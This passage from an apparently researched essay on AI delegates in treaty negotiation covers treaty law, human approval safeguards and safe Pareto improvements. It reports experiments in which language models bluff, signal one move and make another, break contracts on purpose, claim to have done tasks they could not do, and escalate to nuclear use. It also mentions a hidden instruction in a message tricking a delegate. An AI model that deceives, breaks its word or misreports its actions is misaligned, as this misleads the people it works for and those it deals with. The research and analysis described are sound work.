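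American officials kept denying the trade for decades, as the National Security Archive has documented, so many people concluded from the crisis that toughness alone had won. A delegate trained on the record of past negotiations would be learning from one that omits some of the most important concessions.

### How treaty practice slows things down

Diplomats have built many pauses into treaty-making, partly because slow communications once left ambassadors acting on old instructions. A state usually binds itself only near the end of the process.

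| Step | What the state does | Is it bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Tells its negotiators what to seek and what to refuse | No |
| Provisional agreement | Treats parts of the text as settled while others stay open | No |
| Initialling | Confirms that this is the text the negotiators agreed | Usually not |
| Signature | Approves the text, often subject to ratification | Mainly not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
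| Ratification | Gives final consent, often after a vote in parliament | Yes, once the treaty takes effect |

Some treaties bind states on signature, without ratification. A document called full powers names the people who may sign for the state and gives them formal authority to do so. A negotiator's mandate is separate and usually secret, so a negotiator may have the legal power to sign a deal that the mandate forbids.

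Provisional agreement helps negotiators find joint gains because they can reopen one issue to trade it against another. In the talks on Britain's departure from the European Union, the two sides coloured the settled passages of the draft green, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Suppose A and B provisionally split the fishing quota in half and then turn to the river. If the split were final, they could no longer agree that one side takes the whole quota and the other the whole river. Since it is provisional, they can still make that trade, which raises the value each side gets from 50 to 70.

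Many treaties also leave a way out after ratification. A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. An escape clause lets a state suspend its obligations temporarily in specified circumstances, and a withdrawal clause lets it leave permanently, usually after a period of notice. *The Continent of International Law*, by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, studies a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations and finds withdrawal clauses in 70% of them and escape clauses in 19%. Koremenos also found that the length of notice, and the time a state must wait before giving it, vary systematically, although some lawyers had dismissed withdrawal clauses as boilerplate. She argues that states choose vague language and reservations deliberately too.

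A right to withdraw limits the harm from a hasty commitment, but it also makes a state's promises less credible. In the territorial dispute, B attacks now unless A can bind itself for next year. If A could leave the settlement on twelve months' notice, it could give notice on the day it signed and be free by the time it was stronger, so B would still attack. A longer notice period would protect B. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more willing to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods, and that they prefer withdrawal clauses worded like those they have accepted before.

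The naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice to withdraw. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 and was free at the end of 1936. This gave the other parties two years to prepare but no way to make Japan stay. The restraint that The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* credits to the conference gave way to renewed competition.

### A software delegate under the Vienna Convention

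The main rules on making and leaving treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. Its drafters assumed that negotiators were people. Under Article 7, a "person" represents a state if they produce a document called full powers, or if the practice of the states concerned shows that those states meant to do without it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need the document. On an ordinary reading, software cannot hold full powers.

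Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state afterwards confirms it. The International Law Commission's *Reports of the Commission to the General Assembly* (1966), which explain the draft articles, mention a delegate who signed a 1951 convention on the names of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although he had authority only from Norway. The mistake did no harm, because the convention required ratification and Sweden ratified it. An AI delegate's acceptance of terms today would probably have the same status as that signature for Sweden. But a state can also confirm by its behaviour. If A starts fishing under terms that its delegate accepted, it will have trouble claiming later that it never agreed.

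States could work around Article 7. The Convention lets them express consent by any means they agree on, so ministers could sign a framework treaty under which any quota the two AI delegates settle on takes effect after 48 hours. The ministers would approve this method once, and the delegates would make the later commitments. This seems the most likely way for AI delegates to acquire real authority, because it needs no change in the law.

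Article 14 requires ratification if the treaty calls for it, the negotiating states agreed on it, or a representative's full powers or signature make consent subject to it. One sentence in the document authorising a delegate could therefore keep its signature from binding the state. But Article 18 bars a state that has signed subject to ratification from defeating the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. If A's delegate has signed away the river, A may not permanently divert it while parliament debates. A delegate that signed a hundred drafts a year could leave its government with a hundred such duties to track.

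Under Article 46, a state can't escape a treaty because its consent broke domestic law, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a fundamentally important rule on who may conclude treaties. Breaching a constitutional requirement for a parliamentary vote might qualify, but breaching an office rule that two officials must check the delegate's output almost certainly would not. Under Article 47, a state can't rely on a limit it placed on its representative's authority unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand.

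This puts the owner of an AI delegate in an awkward position. Suppose A privately tells its delegate to accept nothing below 60, and a hidden instruction in one of B's messages tricks it into accepting 40. A's secret limit is no defence under Article 47, but if A had revealed the limit, B would have offered 60 and no more. A can avoid this by announcing a rule about procedure instead, for example that no terms bind it without the foreign minister's signature. B then knows exactly when A is bound and learns nothing about A's minimum. (In this case A might also have a claim under Article 49, which deals with fraud.)

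Article 48 allows a state to plead error, but only about a fact or situation that formed an essential basis of its consent. A delegate's invented figure for the size of the fish stock might count, but a bad bargain would not. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the error by its own conduct or had reason to notice it, and B could argue that both are true of a government that let a machine negotiate without checking its figures.

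Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. If state B's delegate obtained a river treaty by threatening to bomb state A's dams, the treaty would not bind A, whether a person or a program made the threat. This makes military threats less useful, at least where a court or other states will side with A. The rule offers little protection against sanctions, because the conference that adopted the convention in 1969 condemned political and economic pressure only in a separate declaration.

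Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A delegate that dropped the clause to make its promise more convincing might bind the state for decades, so governments would do well to make the clause a requirement of the mandate.

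### Does human approval solve the problem?

The simplest safeguard is to let AI delegates propose terms that bind nobody until a person approves them. This would prevent many accidental clashes. The earlier example had a three-day verification delay. If demands there became binding only a week after they were announced, each state would learn of the other's demand in time to withdraw its own. One of them would still have to give way, though, and neither Wilson nor Lodge did, even with far longer than a week.

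Approval works best if both sides require it. Suppose A's minister takes two weeks to review each deal, while B's delegate can bind B at once. B can commit to 85 during the review, leaving A's minister to choose between 35 and nothing. A government that adopts the safeguard alone may therefore get a worse deal, and might abandon the safeguard under pressure. A treaty that required approval on both sides would remove this disadvantage, provided that each side could verify that the other complied.

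A minister can also easily sign an agreement without much thought. If delegates produced 50 agreements a month, a minister who did nothing else for 160 working hours would have about three hours for each, and would probably read a summary written by another AI system. The review would be more useful if people or software independent of the delegate gave the minister a list of what the other side had already committed to and where the demands clash. A parliament adds publicity and different interests, but it usually has to accept or reject the whole package. Its vote can decide a question that the negotiators could not settle, as happened with the removal of the Israeli settlements after Camp David.

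On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under the first, AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use.

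Burnham was talking mainly about AI that improves itself, and the announcement does not mention diplomacy. Applied to an AI delegate, the principle would rule out any commitment that its government could not stop. This would make races less tempting, but it would also rule out some useful promises, including the one that would have kept B from attacking. The principle is also hard to guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Governments may also not agree on the principle. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* reports that when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the G20 in November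 2025 that humans must keep the ultimate responsibility for decisions, the United States had already rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

Requiring approval of treaty terms also doesn't cover most threats. The Vienna Convention applies to written agreements between states, and a threat is usually neither an agreement nor subject to ratification. Austria's ultimatum, Hughes's opening speech and Kennedy's warning of September 1962 all changed what other governments expected before there was any treaty to approve. A rule for AI delegates would have to cover public demands, sanctions and military orders as well as signatures. Even such a rule would only ensure that humans make the decision, and humans can also commit too soon. In July 1914, ministers and monarchs personally approved the blank cheque, the ultimatum and the mobilisations.

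## How language models handle threats and promises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states and companies to study how they threaten, bluff and keep promises. The models escalate readily and often break promises when they gain from it. Racing to commit is a separate behavior, and there is little evidence yet on whether models would do it.

The best-known early system was Cicero, which Meta presented in the journal *Science* in 2022. Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, without being bound by what they said. In 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average. Meta's team called it largely honest because it wrote its messages to match the moves it was planning. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a review of AI deception. In one game Cicero, playing France,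 plotted with Germany against England while promising England protection. It could also drop a plan, and the promise that went with it, as soon as it found a better move.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

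### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built longer games in which a leader's reputation could matter. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then produced a public signal of what it would do and privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

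The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number, such as 20 for limited sanctions, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

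Each nuclear-level action also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which pushed the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

| Model | Action close to signal | Went further than signal | Did less than signal | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
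|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's signals were most reliable when little was at stake. It did what it had announced in 84% of its milder actions, but went further than announced in 70% of its actions scored between 200 and 500, mostly nuclear threats and demonstrations. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

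The pattern is probably real, but the scoring exaggerates it. An action counted as a match if it fell within 50 points of the signal, so a leader could announce artillery exchanges (60), start an all-out conventional war (100) and still count as honest. Payne also grouped the turns by the action taken, which tends to put surprise escalations among the more extreme actions.

### Threats, credibility and concessions

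The models made 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 (27%). Payne concludes that threats provoke counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the figures support only a weaker claim, because the other 73% includes opponents who carried on as before. Payne also gives no rate of de-escalation for turns without a threat, so the threats may have helped a little, done nothing or made things worse. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, often without acting on them, so the result is mostly about one model whose threats opponents had learned to ignore.

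Carrying out a threat didn't work much better. In the appendix, opponents de-escalated after 4 of 28 actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike, or 14%. (The main text gives 18%.)

The finding that mutual credibility speeds up conflict is weaker still, because it comes from the three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other highly credible, reached the nuclear options on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game ran for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear options on turn 1. The effect of credibility evidently depends on what opponents believe a leader will do. Opponents believed that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and they took advantage of this in the games without a deadline.

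Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7%.

The game gave the models almost no reason to compromise. A concession lost territory and gained nothing, since the states could not sign a treaty and got no credit for ending the crisis. The score counted territory but not deaths, so a state could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack as long as its rival did not launch one on the same turn. One scenario included a warning that appearing weak would trigger "a cascade of defections" among allies. The trade experiments described earlier, in which models agreed to nearly every deal, suggest that models' willingness to compromise depends heavily on what the rules reward.

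### What a deadline changed

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

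In another game, GPT-5.2 had often signalled more drastic action than it took. On turn 18, for example, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but carried out a conventional assault (80). On turn 19 it signalled a campaign of nuclear strikes (725) and chose that same action, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini couldn't see the turn 19 signal until the turn was over, and had predicted a conventional attack because of GPT-5.2's record of bluffing.

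Payne suggests that training on human ratings, which reward harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 very reluctant to use violence but still capable of it when defeat was near. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, while Gemini deliberately chose it once.

The deadline may not be the whole cause either. The scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes. In one, losing would mean the end of the government, and in another, the side that struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. It would be easy to run each scenario with and without a deadline.

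Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The leaders faced no parliament, voters or cabinet that could restrain them or punish them for backing down. They had no private channel like the one between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador. All three models are now out of date, so how each one behaved matters less than how much their behaviour differed under the same rules. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

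### Announcements that nothing enforces

Simpler games make it easier to see when a model breaks its word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in six standard games where each player's intended action is announced before anyone acts. The models departed from their announced action in about 57% of scenarios. Most models gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Some departures helped every player, so not all of them were betrayals. The researchers also tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones a sensible player might never make.

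*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, recorded each model's private plan before its announcement. Most departures from the announcements were already in the private plan, including over 90% of those in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

Some models also treated announcements as binding while others treated them as just talk. The resulting gap in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. A delegate would give way to bluffs if it took every announcement as binding, and would hold out against real commitments if it took them all as talk.

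### Breaking a contract when it pays

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play a caterer and a customer. The caterer and customer negotiate a contract for several weeks of meals in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer decides each payment and the caterer each delivery, while ingredient prices change and food spoils.

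The models signed 159 contracts in 162 attempts, but 15% of the contracts did not leave both sides better off. A simple rule that starts with a high target, lowers it as the deadline approaches and accepts any offer that meets the current target did better, especially when prices and deliveries were uncertain. The models also left out clauses about what would happen if something went wrong, unless the researchers prompted them to include some.

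The researchers tested whether the models would keep a contract by giving them ready-made ones and pairing them with a program that kept the contract unless the model broke it first. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically receiving all the food and then withholding the last payment. It finished about 6% richer than a customer that kept the contract. The models did not keep contracts more often when the contracts were easier to fulfil, and a preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

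In the catering game nothing discouraged a breach, because the instructions told the models to maximise their own payoff and the game ended after the last payment. States usually have to deal with each other again. When the researchers told the models that they would meet the same partner repeatedly, or simply told them not to break the contract first, the rate of breaches fell to between 3% and 13%. That range is probably a better guide to diplomacy than 90% is. However, a government could still end up with a delegate that breaks agreements just by telling it to win.

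### Contracts that software enforces

If a delegate's word is unreliable, the parties can let software carry out the promise. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with CT-Bench, a game on a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Two players move from one corner to the opposite corner, using up a chip of the square's colour with each step. One player has red chips and the other blue, apart from a few green ones for the goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5.

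On some boards, each player needs two chips from the other. If both help, each finishes with 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70. If Red accepts Blue's help and then refuses to help in return, Red keeps two more chips and scores 80, while Blue never reaches the goal and scores 0. Without a contract, the six models that Wyse and colleagues tested did not make 32% of the transfers they had promised, on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the small Qwen-3-30B.

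The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreed terms into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who lacked the promised chips scored nothing. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model decided each turn whether the contract covered the move.

| Agreement on boards where each player needs the other | Games in which both reach the goal |
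|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract turned into code | 79% |

Across all boards, the coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The contracts in ordinary language lowered the score on these boards, although they promised about as many chips. Both kinds usually covered only some of the chips a player needed, so the players still had to trade during the game. With a contract in ordinary language, they traded less and nearly always cited the contract as their reason for turning down a trade. They seem to have relied on an agreement that didn't get them to the goal, and two states with a vague treaty could easily do the same.

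On boards where Red could reach the goal alone and Blue could not, the coded contracts raised Blue's score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red had a strong bargaining position but didn't exploit it. When the contracts divided points instead of chips, however, many became one-sided, and a Red player that made take-it-or-leave-it offers finished 7.4 points ahead on average. This resembles the bargaining Schelling described, except that nothing held Red to its ultimatum if Blue refused.

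The evidence that models can use enforceable promises is encouraging but limited. Each model played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board, and none of the six is among today's best. A contract also took effect only if both players accepted it, which happened 86% of the time. CT-Bench therefore provides good evidence about treaties that both sides sign, but none about demands that one side commits to alone.

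### Promises a delegate can't keep

A model can also fail to keep a promise because it never had the means. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and the like to four small open-weight models that had no tools for the job. In 46% of their replies, the models promised the impossible or claimed to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 4%, though it was also the judge that graded the replies. (The judge was somewhat too strict. After correcting for every possible false alarm, the researchers still put the small models' rate at no less than 31.5%.)

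Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do cut the rate to 25%. Strict instructions to promise nothing without a tool cut it by about 41 points, but also led models to refuse to set reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones cut the rate slightly more and caused fewer needless refusals.

An AI delegate would face a harder version of this problem. It might have authority to sign a treaty on the river but no control over the engineers who run the dam or the parliament that must approve the money. Tang and colleagues also count a promise as empty if the agent makes it on behalf of someone it can't direct. President Wilson's promise to defend France was empty in much the same way, so a government should probably check each promise against a list of what the state can deliver.

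It also has to be clear who can cancel a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an office assistant promised a worker, Alice, that it would do something later, such as book a room. Someone then told the assistant not to do it. Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by company policy, was entitled to cancel the promise.

Small models often forgot valid cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B went ahead with a booking in 69% of cases after Alice herself had cancelled it. Larger models tended to accept cancellations from anyone. Without a written policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of cases when a colleague told it to and in every case when Alice's manager did. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel nearly eliminated this error in GPT-6.1 Sol, but it didn't stop the small models from forgetting. Letting the models keep a written record of their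 promises mostly fixed the forgetting. The record worked well only with the policy, because otherwise the models also recorded invalid cancellations.

If A's delegate has promised water to B, B can release the delegate from that promise but A's water minister can't, even though the minister outranks everyone else the delegate talks to. The office experiment did not test this kind of conflict because everyone worked for the same company. But a delegate that drops a promise whenever any official tells it to would make a poor commitment device, however firm its instructions were. A delegate that ignored its own government would be worse in other ways, so the treaty should specify who can cancel which commitments.

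### How to test for a race

None of these experiments lets a delegate make the kind of commitment the race argument describes, one that is unilateral, irrevocable and made when the delegate chooses. Payne's leaders could ignore their own signals, and their opponents saw the signals too late to react on the same turn. The catering contracts aren't binding, and the coded contracts in CT-Bench bind only if the other side consents.

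Payne's games give mixed evidence about timing. GPT-5.2 escalated most when time was running out, after many turns of restraint, which is almost the opposite of rushing to commit first. Half of the deadline games ended at least three turns early and half at or near the deadline. Gemini deliberately started a nuclear war on turn 4, which looks more like a race to commit first. But Gemini was acting on an advantage described in the prompt for that scenario, where the first to strike would probably survive.

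If broken promises lead delegates to expect lies from each other, merely announcing a final demand gains them nothing, so they have no reason to hurry to make one. But that distrust also makes enforceable commitments more valuable, and any race would be to make those.

A direct test could give two delegates ten rounds to divide the fish and the river. Each delegate would know its own state's priorities and receive one clue per round about the other state's. In any round, a delegate could lock in a minimum demand, which software would then enforce. The researchers would run four versions of the test.

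| Who can lock in a demand | What the version measures |
|---|---|
| Nobody | How often the delegates agree without commitments |
| Only A | How long A waits when it has no rival |
| Both, and each sees the other's demand at once | Whether A commits earlier because B might |
| Both, but each sees the other's demand three rounds later | How many more demands clash because of the delay |

The researchers can measure racing by how much earlier A commits when B can also commit than when B can't. The software enforces every demand, so a delegate can't break its word, which would distinguish racing from dishonesty. Recording the size of a demand separately from its timing would distinguish racing from greed. The instructions should give the payoffs without suggesting that moving first wins or that backing down is shameful.

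A race to commit also requires that the other side give way to a commitment, and researchers could check this first. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, has suitable prompts. In one, the other party only states what it intends to do, while in another it has signed a binding legal agreement with significant penalties. If models respond to both in the same way, a delegate gains no more by binding itself than by stating its intention.

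In the game of chicken described earlier, when each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, perfectly calculating states commit 30% of the time, or 10% if breakdown means war. A model that committed much more often than this, or that committed just as often when breakdown meant war, would be dangerously hasty. Researchers would need about 350 independent choices in each condition to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 40% reliably. Collecting these from language models is cheap, but running the same game with experienced diplomats would be expensive. Without the diplomats' results, researchers can't tell whether AI delegates commit too early more often than people do.

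## Agreements that make breakdown cheaper without settling who gets what

AI delegates that can bind themselves will sometimes make incompatible demands. Two states could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand on what happens when they do, even if the states never agree on who deserves what. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a theory of such agreements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it.

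An ordinary Pareto improvement can be hard to agree on before talks begin, because the two sides may expect different results. Suppose A and B can each commit to a demand for 85, and each expects the other to give way. Neither would then accept a sure 70 instead of negotiating. A safe improvement replaces each possible result with one that is at least as good for both sides. If A would have won 85, it still gets at least 85, and if both would have committed and ended up with nothing, both get something better. The two states can therefore accept it without agreeing on a fair split, or even on what would have happened.

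### Two commissions and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament trusts a commission's judgement more than its own, so it lets the commission decide whether to send the army to claim the desert or keep it at home to guard the border.

| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
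| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can do better by changing their instructions. They tell the commissions not to use the armies and to choose only between sending an unarmed leader to claim the desert and making no claim. They also make the commissioners treat two unarmed claims as if they had started a war, for example by cutting their pay by the same amount. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one, since an unarmed country would otherwise risk invasion.

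The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Aliceland still gets the desert when it alone would have claimed it. But if both countries claim it, they no longer go to war, and each gets 1 instead of −3. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

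The proof assumes that the commissions never pick an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and units. These are mild assumptions about a calculating player, but a commissioner who knows that no soldier will die may not fear a pay cut as much as a war. An AI delegate might be better at treating the two alike, if its designers can control what it cares about.

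### Token games

Outsiders can't easily check what a commissioner or an AI delegate really fears. Token games avoid this problem because the states only make promises that others can check afterwards. The two states first promise which real outcome they will carry out for each pair of moves. Each then writes down a move that has no effect by itself, and both reveal their moves at once.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example called Chicken with Concede. Two players can each dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player a payoff of 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never normally concede, since swerving always gives them at least 1.

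| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. The extra value comes from the second player's concession, which produces 8 points in total, while no other pair of moves in the table produces more than 6. Unless both players write "dare", the second really concedes. The second then receives 3 of the 8 points if only the first wrote "dare", 5 if only the second did, and 4 if both wrote "swerve". If both write "dare", a lottery makes them really dare with probability 5/12 and really swerve otherwise, which is worth −2 on average.

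The agreement keeps a 5/12 chance of disaster, even though both players could swerve, because they would dare more often if two dares carried no penalty. The same formula applies to every payoff, so the reward for daring stays in proportion to the risk. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares one time in six in either game, and the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

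The players could keep the deterrent without a real disaster if, in its place, they both swerved and then each destroyed something worth 5, which would also leave them with −2. The loss would have to be real, because if they gave that value to a cause they cared about, a clash would hurt less and they would risk clashes more often.

An earlier paper by the same pair, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describes a version without payments. Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part with its navy or with an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the token game, the same moves lead to a lottery that gives the bolder country control of the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and the other country with probability 1/3. This is worth 5 and 2, because one country running the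 whole seaway creates more value than one running only the disputed part. (Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, which turns a naval war worth −10 into −4. The paper's table has −5.5, apparently a slip.)

Everyone can see afterwards who controls the seaway and whether the countries obeyed the lottery, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce the deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also point out that governments could play such a game without delegating it.

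A token game cannot help in some disputes. When A and B divide the fish and the river, a state that commits alone gets 85 and the other gets 35. That deal is already on the Pareto frontier, with no unused concession that could improve it, so the formula has to leave both 85 and 35 unchanged. A straight-line formula that leaves two numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so a clash would still be worth 0.

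Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the risk of a clash to an outsider. Suppose the payoffs are money. A and B promise always to make the efficient swap, worth 140 in total, and to pay the outsider whatever would have been lost in the original game. They owe 140 if both would have committed and 20 if only one would have. If each state commits 30% of the time, the contract is worth 21 on average to the outsider. Selling it at that price and splitting the proceeds raises each state's expected payoff from 59.5 to 70.

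This is insurance in reverse, since the states receive a fixed sum now and pay out if things go badly. The outsider must have no influence over the talks, because a bank or third country that stood to collect 140 after a clash would have a reason to provoke one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine moves per player, to see how often such improvements exist. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. This is good evidence that payments help, but it says little about how often states would find an improvement, because real treaty negotiations aren't randomly generated games.

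### Keeping the demands and replacing the war

Two delegates could also make their usual demands and change only what happens if the demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this renegotiation. It builds on programs that read each other before they act. A renegotiating program does the following:

1. It checks whether the other program renegotiates too. If not, it bargains as usual.
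2. It works out what would happen if both programs bargained as usual.
3. If that result is wasteful, it compares the replacements the two programs propose.
4. If the proposals match, it carries out the replacement. Otherwise it sticks to the original result.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems bargain over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each adds a line to its program saying that if they clash, both will try to take over without doomsday devices. They make the same demands and still fight, but much less destructively.

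States could replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. In the territorial dispute, war today is worth 110 to B and 70 to A. The lottery is worth 120 to B and 80 to A, because neither side suffers the losses of fighting.

However, the two states would have to agree on the lottery's odds, and each may overrate its own army. Together they would lose 20 of the territory's 200 points by fighting, so a lottery can suit both only if their estimates of their own chances of winning the war add up to no more than 110%. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how they could avoid this problem by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. Two overconfident governments could both accept, since each would expect to win the simulation. But they would have to tell whoever ran it the true strength of their forces, which governments usually keep secret.

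The loser could also reject the result. If B lost the lottery today, it would get nothing by keeping its word and could still expect 110 from attacking. Renegotiation therefore requires states to be able to bind their future governments, and that ability would have prevented the war in the first place. Renegotiation is easier to apply when the worst outcome is a delegate carrying out a threat, because both states can then change their delegates' instructions before the talks.

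### Threats aimed at something harmless

Another idea is to give a delegate a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that threats can be aimed at something its principal does not value. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann, who compares a surrogate goal to a "honeypot", named the idea and published it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

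In the earlier example, A threatens sanctions that would cost B 40 and A 10. B could instruct its delegate to treat A burning 10 of its own money as just as bad as the sanctions. A could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what it wants. If B refused and A followed through, the states would end at (−10, 0) instead of (−10, −40).

B can give A a reason to switch by treating a fire that costs A only 9 as seriously as sanctions that cost A 10. A then prefers to threaten the fire, and if the threat fails, the states end up at (−9, 0), which is better for both than sanctions. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls B's policy concession-equivalent, because B is equally likely to give in to either threat when the costs are in the chosen ratio. B's delegate doesn't have to hate burning money, but it must reliably respond as if it did.

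B pays for this by weakening its bargaining position a little. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates the loss with the Nash solution. If a threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and the threatener is certain to carry it out, the target buys it off for

(T − C) / 2

which is 15 points for the sanctions. A threat that costs A only 9 raises this to 15.5. B thus loses half a point whenever it gives in and saves 40 whenever it refuses and A follows through. The surrogate goal is worthwhile if A would otherwise carry out more than about one threat in 80.

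Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If A would really lose only 6 from the sanctions, it will ignore a decoy from which it would lose 9. B could offer a decoy from which A would lose only 5, but A might then extract larger concessions. Surrogate goals also protect only against threats, so a decoy won't divert A if it wants the river for itself.

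### When a cheaper clash causes more clashes

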